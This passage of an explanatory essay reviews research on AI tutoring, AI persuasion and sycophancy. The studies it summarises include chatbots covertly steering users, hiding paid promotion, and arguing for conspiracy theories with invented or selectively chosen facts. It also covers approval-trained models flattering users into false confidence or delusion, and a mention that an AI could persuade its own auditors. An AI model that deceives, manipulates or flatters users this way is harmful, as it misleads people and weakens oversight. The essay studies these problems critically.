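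Much of the difference in these trials' results comes from what the AI replaced. In *StudentBench* it replaced an hour of irrelevant videos, and in Sierra Leone, ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. In Tennessee it replaced small-group teaching and practice software that already worked to some extent. The same tutor would look better in the first two settings than in the third. Motivation matters too, since people who volunteer for an hour of test preparation are more likely to answer a tutor's questions than twelve-year-olds in a compulsory remedial class.

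### Explaining the work or doing it

Most people use chatbots that are not set up as tutors and will write an essay for anyone who asks. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested whether students still learn from one. They gave each of 211 Middlebury College undergraduates an unfamiliar subject: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. The students had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and had ChatGPT open on their computers. The rest could use only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia and the library.

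Everyone then took a short test without any help. About a week later they returned for a longer test and a new essay on the same subject, again with no AI or other resources. They hadn't known there would be more tests, and none said they had studied for one.

Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead. About 30% of them had never used the AI, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and the gain shrinks to 0.15 SD without those who admitted to it. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but chance alone would produce a difference like that week's about 7% of the time. The result is easier to believe because it is close to the average of 0.19 SD that Contractor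 and Reyes calculated from 14 other experiments with unaided tests.

They also read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the AI users by whether the AI had worked with them, mostly by explaining things, or had done the work for them. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| How students used the AI | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | First essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
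|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help them work | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both ways | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had the AI do the work handed in by far the best essays. A week later, writing alone, they had lost that entire advantage, while students who had used the AI for explanations were still slightly ahead on both measures. Judging learning by the first essays would have ranked the groups almost exactly backwards, which is why it matters so much whether researchers take the AI away before testing people.

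Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model in which writing an essay normally teaches the writer something. If an AI can produce the essay, a student who mainly wants a good grade has less reason to write. The student also has less reason to read, because knowing more no longer improves what they hand in. An AI that explains things gives students more reason to read, because they learn more from each minute of reading.

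The table can't prove that asking for explanations caused the lasting gains. The students chose how to use the AI, and those who handed over the essay may have cared less about the subject to begin with. There were also only six or seven of them, nine per cent of the AI users, so their test results could easily have come out differently.

Better evidence comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes review. Learners in each experiment had the same AI, but researchers randomly steered some of them towards using it as a tutor, for example by telling the AI to withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the others, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam scores. So how people use an AI seems to affect how much they learn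 from it, but good advice isn't always enough.

In one respect, the experiment's conditions were more favourable to AI than ordinary life is. Both groups spent almost the whole 35 minutes on the task, and the group with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, many students would presumably have finished early and done something else. Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. In some other experiments, students who had practised with an AI then did worse on their own.

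Students were also poor judges of their own learning. Those with AI did better on the first test but rated their knowledge no higher than the others did. Those without it guessed that AI would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. People's reports that a chatbot has taught them a lot, or nothing, are therefore not a reliable guide to what they have learned.

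### Beyond the syllabus

School tests show what people can do with what they have learned. Someone who can solve a new equation alone has acquired an ability, however persuasive or pleasant their tutor was. Trials that use such tests are therefore better evidence of lasting improvement than surveys of belief, at least in subjects where experts agree on the answers.

But in a school subject, somebody has already decided which questions matter, put them in a sensible order and written down the answers. In the first British trial, Eedi even gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer to each question. An adult who wants to know whether immigration lowers wages, or why a war began, has none of this help. The AI must decide which evidence to present and how to describe disagreements among experts. A maths trial can't test whether it does this fairly, and there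 is no answer key to check it against.

The essays in Contractor and Reyes's experiment come closer to the kind of understanding that Sutskever's claim requires. One prompt, which had no single right answer, asked students to analyse the technical, economic and political barriers to carbon capture, decide which was most critical and defend their choice with examples. A week later, students who had earlier been allowed to use AI wrote essays without it, and graders rated these 0.24 SD better overall, with the largest improvement in the use of evidence. This is encouraging, though the result was statistically weak and the students were writing about a subject they had already studied. The graders could judge whether an argument was clear and well supported, but not whether the student had picked the barrier that will actually hold the technology back.

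Those students had also written 500 words on what they had just learned, which few people do after consulting a chatbot. Someone who asks an AI about inflation out of curiosity has no essay to hand in, so they aren't tempted to have the AI write it. But they also have no assignment that makes them put the explanation into their own words, which could show them what they haven't understood.

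## Can the same AI persuade people of falsehoods?

An AI arguing for a falsehood can shift people's beliefs about as much as one arguing for the truth, at least when people are unsure what to believe and have agreed to talk about it. This complicates a hopeful finding from the conspiracy experiments, that the AI changed minds mainly by giving people evidence. Evidence is a good reason to change one's mind, but a false claim that sounds like evidence can be just as convincing, and few people can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

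### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose someone asks an AI advisor whether to put their savings into a certain fund, and the company behind the advisor earns a commission on every sale. The advisor might compare the fund's fees and past returns with those of a cheaper fund, disclose the commission and recommend the first fund anyway. This would be rational persuasion, because the saver could weigh the reasons and disagree. The advisor might instead deceive the saver by saying that the fund has never had a losing year when it has had three. It could also manipulate the saver without saying anything false. If the saver had mentioned a father who ran out of money in old age, the advisor could keep bringing him up, describe only the fund's good years and suggest deciding today.

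Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define the terms in much the same way. A rational persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and sound reasons, which succeed only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens that person's ability to reason. Akbulut and colleagues class deception, deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The method used on the frightened saver would be wrong even if the fund did well and made the saver richer.

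Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts on which manipulators bypass people's reason, trick them or pressure them, and gives cases that each account misses. One influential version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits an advisor that leaves out the fund's bad years. But people also commonly call guilt trips and a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, though neither is usually hidden. For judging an AI advisor, it is probably enough to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits someone's reasoning instead of informing it.

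Many accounts also assume that a manipulator has intentions, which a chatbot may lack. The philosopher Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* reduces this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence. On his view, manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to show the other person good reasons. In one of his examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has noticed that they care about it. The voters may end up with true beliefs and sound reasons, but Klenk still thinks she has manipulated them.

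By that standard, a company that trains a chatbot to give whichever reply changes the most minds is building a manipulator, even if most of the replies are true. The standard also counts against the conspiracy experiments, since researchers usually told the AI to persuade, though it worked about as well when they told it only to inform.

### Who might steer an advisor

A chatbot's owner is best placed to steer it, because the owner writes instructions that users never see. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of people believe. It notes that a company could be far subtler, for instance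 by favouring some sources and arguments over others.

A government could run its own chatbot or put pressure on a company that runs one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that persuasive AI could favour those who already have the most resources, such as states, large companies and political campaigns. They add that even if everyone had equal access to the best models, suppliers would gain influence because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

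Advertisers have the most obvious motive to use AI to persuade people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a promoted book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% chose one. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, people detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

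The AI might also have aims of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a system whose objectives differ from its overseers' could persuade the people responsible for auditing it. Persuasion experiments don't test this, because researchers choose the AI's goal, but a system with its own goal could presumably use the same methods.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than human experts do. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, top performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers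 from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the ordinary workers by 8.2. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

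Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. For both people and AIs, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were inaccurate, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

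An advantage that depends on typing speed may shrink in speech, since a debater can say 54 words in about 20 seconds. The conversations were also all between strangers, and people may trust a friend or their own doctor more than fluent text.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

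These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

### Does training for persuasion make an AI less accurate?

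Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs that were trying to persuade them. They then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate.

The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, made the models 27% more persuasive than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 version) were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

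The researchers also trained models to persuade, using a reward function that scored each reply by how much it was likely to change the person's mind, not by how much people would approve of it. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

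The newer of two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not disclose exactly how it trained either version, so the comparison can't show that a change aimed at persuasion caused the drop. The researchers' own test, which found a smaller drop, is better evidence that such a change can reduce accuracy.

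The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to supply 25 facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, an AI could be both persuasive and accurate, but a developer who rewarded only persuasion would have no reason to expect accuracy.

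Psychological techniques mattered less than people often fear. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more successful. Their results also differed between countries and between health, finance and public policy, so findings about British politics may not hold for medical advice in India.

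### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

On most political issues, both sides have true things to say, so these experiments can't show whether truth itself helps a persuader. Costello and colleagues came closer to testing this in experiments where they had AIs promote conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and the analysis included only people who rated its likelihood between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always arguing for the correct position.

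In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically distinguishable. The experiment therefore found no truth advantage on average, where truth advantage is the extent to which arguing for a true claim persuades more than arguing for a false one.

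Similar changes in belief can still affect accuracy by different amounts. If someone started with 55% belief in a false theory and moved by the average amount, the squared distance between their belief and the truth would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 after debunking, but rise to 0.47 after a conversation promoting the theory. By this measure, the misleading AI would reduce accuracy more than the debunking AI would improve it.

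The misleading AI also made a slightly better impression than the debunking AI. Participants rated its arguments as stronger and said it told them more that was new to them. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. The difference in trust is small, and it reverses in one analysis that pools all four experiments. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the misleading AI more because it affirmed a theory they already half believed, an effect that resembles flattery.

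Other results are more encouraging. Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the AI argued for the theory. The researchers also told people in the misled group that the AI might have used false information, and had a second AI rebut its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed each false claim, which seldom happens when a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary life.

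The table shows what happened when researchers told different AIs to argue for the theory. The GPT-4o results come from three experiments, and the results for the other models come from a fourth.

| AI | Average change in belief (points out of 100) | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | 5.9% |
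| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at misleading people, while it remained about as effective at debunking. With this instruction, it did not argue for the theory at all in roughly 15% of conversations, and in many of those it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less convincing.

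This may seem to conflict with the finding that made-up information added nothing to political persuasion. A likely explanation is that a model can find plenty of true facts to support either side of a tax debate, but few to support the claim that the Moon landing was faked.

When the AI was told to be truthful, there was still an increase of 4.6 points. An AI can mislead people using only true statements if it selects suggestive facts and leaves out their context, which researchers call paltering. A fact-checker who checked every line of such a conversation might find no errors.

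When GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, even without a special instruction to be truthful. This shows that a developer can build a powerful model that mostly resists promoting a falsehood in this situation, but the other three models did not do so despite standard safeguards. Such protection also works mainly against outsiders who misuse the model, because an owner who wanted to mislead people could leave it out.

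People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After an AI debunked the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After an AI argued for the theory, the proportion fell with GPT-5.2 and rose by less than 9 points with the other models. People may worry about their reputations when they post something doubtful. If so, a false belief people get from an AI could spread less readily than a correction, although nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

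### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when one has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against whatever the person already thought about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

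Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift has an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The researchers had already become alarmed by how few people the arguments reached, and had added an economics news story and suggested topics of conversation to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect was just 0.068 SD even among people the arguments did reach. This may be because a passing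 mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. People with the altered chatbot also found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Covert steering barely changed opinions about basic income, but it nearly tripled how often people chose promoted e-books. One difference is that the people choosing a book had asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot had a chance to promote one in every conversation. Choosing one unfamiliar book over another also doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion.

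A smaller test by Velez and colleagues suggests that a chatbot sways people more when they talk to it about the subject in question. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 SD, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 SD of the change remained three weeks later. The field experiment is therefore fairly reassuring about a chatbot that people mostly use for other things, but less so about the kind of advisor Sutskever imagined, which people would consult because they wanted to know what to think.

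The experiment lasted only eight weeks and used a chatbot that was unfamiliar to participants, so it offers limited evidence about steering over longer periods. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew, which is evidence against a rapid build-up. But the effect may be different for someone who has used the same chatbot for ten years and had its help through illness, debt and a divorce.

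A determined company could also try harder than the researchers, who deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train it to persuade. But they chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm view, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Making a model larger may not make it much more persuasive, and how the developer trains it may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, less than half the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

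A real shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if every voter used the same chatbot. The field experiment can't show what would happen if a chatbot's owner pushed everyone in the same direction, because its chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An owner could also spread a political slant across hundreds of topics, with an effect on each too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would be easier to catch, since outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. The slant would be much harder to catch if the chatbot adapted it to what it knew about each user, because an auditor with a new account would not see the answers that long-standing users get.

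## What happens when an AI tells people what they want to hear?

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can make people more confident in what they already believe without making them better informed, and people often prefer a sycophantic AI to one that challenges them. A chatbot can become sycophantic simply from users' approval, whereas covert persuasion requires someone to write secret instructions. It is less clear how much harm sycophancy does. In one large experiment, a sycophantic AI still made people's decisions slightly better.

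### How approval becomes flattery

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to leave his job and open a board-game café. The chatbot could call the idea exciting and suggest some names, or it could point out that his budget leaves out the rent. If he and enough people like him give the first kind of reply a thumbs-up, the reward function trained on their ratings will score praise highly. Training then shifts the chatbot towards praising everyone, including people who have never rated an answer. This can happen even if nobody wants flattery, since the man may sincerely think the first reply was more helpful.

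*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes 2023 research at Anthropic in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's opinion, and reward functions trained on their choices tended to score those answers higher. Both sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as for being correct, being safe and pleasing users. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and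 urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, and the model had become too good at winning approval.

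### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisors. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

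One person in the study asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues measured the 51% only on posts where the forum had ruled against the author, so the human figure was zero by design. Reddit users can also be wrong about who behaved badly, but the result held when the researchers used other human judges. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

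This kind of sycophancy is also hard to detect because it can occur without a false statement or even literal agreement. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose AI had disapproved apologised or admitted fault,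 compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed their behaviour.

The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so disapproval may have caused some of the gap by making people humbler. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement anyway. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which is one plausible reason for the effect.

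Agreement can also harden political views. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. They also became more inclined to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. But the researchers had instructed these chatbots to be agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same research.

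Rathje and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme, and that people's enjoyment came from the validation. If that is right, a chatbot could be warm and encouraging without distorting anyone's views, as long as it also presented the facts on the other side.

People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In the conspiracy experiments, people did accept contradiction backed by evidence, but mostly on questions of fact. On political questions, people can more easily attribute a chatbot's disagreement to bias. They may also demand better reasons from a chatbot that contradicts them than from one that agrees with them.

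Lee describes an experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart tested the effects of a chatbot's agreement on more personal questions. The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. Those who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

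The longer, deeper replies are better evidence than people's feeling that they had learned something, because students in the essay experiment judged their own learning badly. Neither the replies nor the feeling shows that anyone made a better decision about their relationship.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, but over time it made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. This could harm the accuracy of people's beliefs as well as their friendships, because friends are often the ones who tell them they are wrong.

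### Why careful reasoning is not enough

Even a perfectly rational person could become falsely confident, so these effects need not come from vanity or laziness. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove this for a user who doesn't realise that a chatbot is choosing its examples to fit what the user already thinks.

Suppose 100 people have seen the same evidence and all give theory A a 70% chance of being true and theory B a 30% chance. When a chatbot asks which they favour, 70 say A and 30 say B. It then gives each person examples generated as if the theory they chose were true. After enough examples, the 70 are almost certain of A and the 30 are almost certain of B. Everyone feels they have learned something, but the group as a whole has learned nothing, because its average belief in A is still 70%.

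Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. An AI then showed them more sequences that followed the rule, and they could revise their guess. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12 but can rule out that guess after seeing 2-8-14.

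When the AI showed random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses fell by 56.8 points out of 100. When GPT-5.1 ran the game with no instructions about which sequences to show, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. When it was told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule, so people did no worse than with the default. The AI's choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than a flattering tone. However, this was only a game, and the chatbot may have taken each guess as a request to illustrate it.

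*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a longer conversation, in which the user's opinion shapes each reply and each reply shapes her next opinion. The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it. The chatbot draws two relevant facts and reports one. She assumes it picked that fact at random and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

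In the model, vaccines are safe, but the evidence is noisy. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the percentages would be reversed. A worrying fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so hearing one should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5.

Suppose she starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous and says she is worried. An impartial chatbot would report a worrying fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that never lies but always sides with her will report one whenever it has drawn at least one, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). One worrying fact raises her odds from 1 to 1.5, which takes her belief from 50% to 60%. A second takes it to 69%, and a third to 77%.

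The same chatbot would have reassured her if she had said that vaccines were safe, so its bias cancels out when her belief in danger is at 50%. As that belief grows, she voices her worries more often, and the bias starts to push her away from the truth. The table gives the chance that the next fact she hears will be worrying, averaged over the opinions she might state.

| Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial chatbot | Truthful chatbot that always sides with her |
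|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the sycophantic chatbot is more likely to push her further from the truth than to bring her back. When she has heard 12 more worrying facts than reassuring ones, she will be more than 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, because reassuring facts remain more common whatever she believes.

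The simulation covered 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts and always said what would please the user, half of the simulated users ended up in a spiral. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but did not eliminate it, and neither did warning users that it might be sycophantic. Warned users could recognize and ignore an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one still misled some of them. Among warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts was even more dangerous than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

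The model proves that a spiral is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. Chandra and colleagues chose its numbers arbitrarily, and their user never talks to a doctor or reads a newspaper. Real evidence on vaccines is also much less evenly balanced than in the model. The model best fits people who have stopped listening to anyone except the chatbot, or who hold a private belief that nobody else has examined.

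Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 such cases collected by the Human Line Project, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious ones. These cases can't show how often this happens, or how many of the people would have become delusional anyway. Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued, which suggests that a warning would not have been enough.

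### When a flatterer is still useful

The best evidence against the gloomier predictions is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money and how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without chatting with an AI first. The AI was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

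Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without the AI. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the AI to drive people apart. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

An AI that gives 63% more arguments for the user's view than against it still gives about five opposing arguments for every eight supporting ones, and some of those five will be new to the user. In the guessing game, by contrast, the default chatbot rarely helped people see that their guess was wrong. People may also know that chatbots flatter them and discount the praise. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. An AI made more sycophantic than people were used to had a smaller benefit, but even this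 version did not move people's views further apart.

This is reassuring about everyday questions, but the participants had no grudge to defend and no history with the chatbot. They also became more confident in their decisions, perhaps more than their small gain in accuracy justified. For a question such as how much to give away, it isn't clear that more similar choices are better ones. Overall, sycophancy probably makes most advice less useful, but still no worse than no advice. The serious harm is likely to fall on people who repeatedly consult the same chatbot about a belief or quarrel that matters a great deal to them.

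### Can developers fix it?

Sycophancy comes from training, so developers should be able to reduce it by training differently. OpenAI's quick return to an earlier model shows that the amount of sycophancy can vary a lot. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a test of seven models under sustained pressure, for instance from a user who keeps insisting that a square has five sides. The worst model affirmed false claims in 12.3% of its responses and the best in 0.08%, so at least one developer has almost solved the problem for plain facts.

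Even an instruction to the model can help. Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with deluded users, as Lee reports. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Having the models also check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. About a quarter of the affirming replies remained, and no real person took part, so we can't tell from this test whether the instruction would have helped someone like Torres.

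The wider market shows less sign of progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, though they found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. These results may understate the problem because they cover only opening messages. Penn State says its researchers and colleagues at MIT found that chatbots tend to become more agreeable over long conversations in which they store details about the user.

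Training a chatbot to disagree more often would not be a good fix, because one that always objects is as uninformative as one that always approves. The chatbot should tell the café owner that he left out the rent only if he did, and developers seldom have an automatic way to check personal advice like this.

### Would people choose the corrected version?

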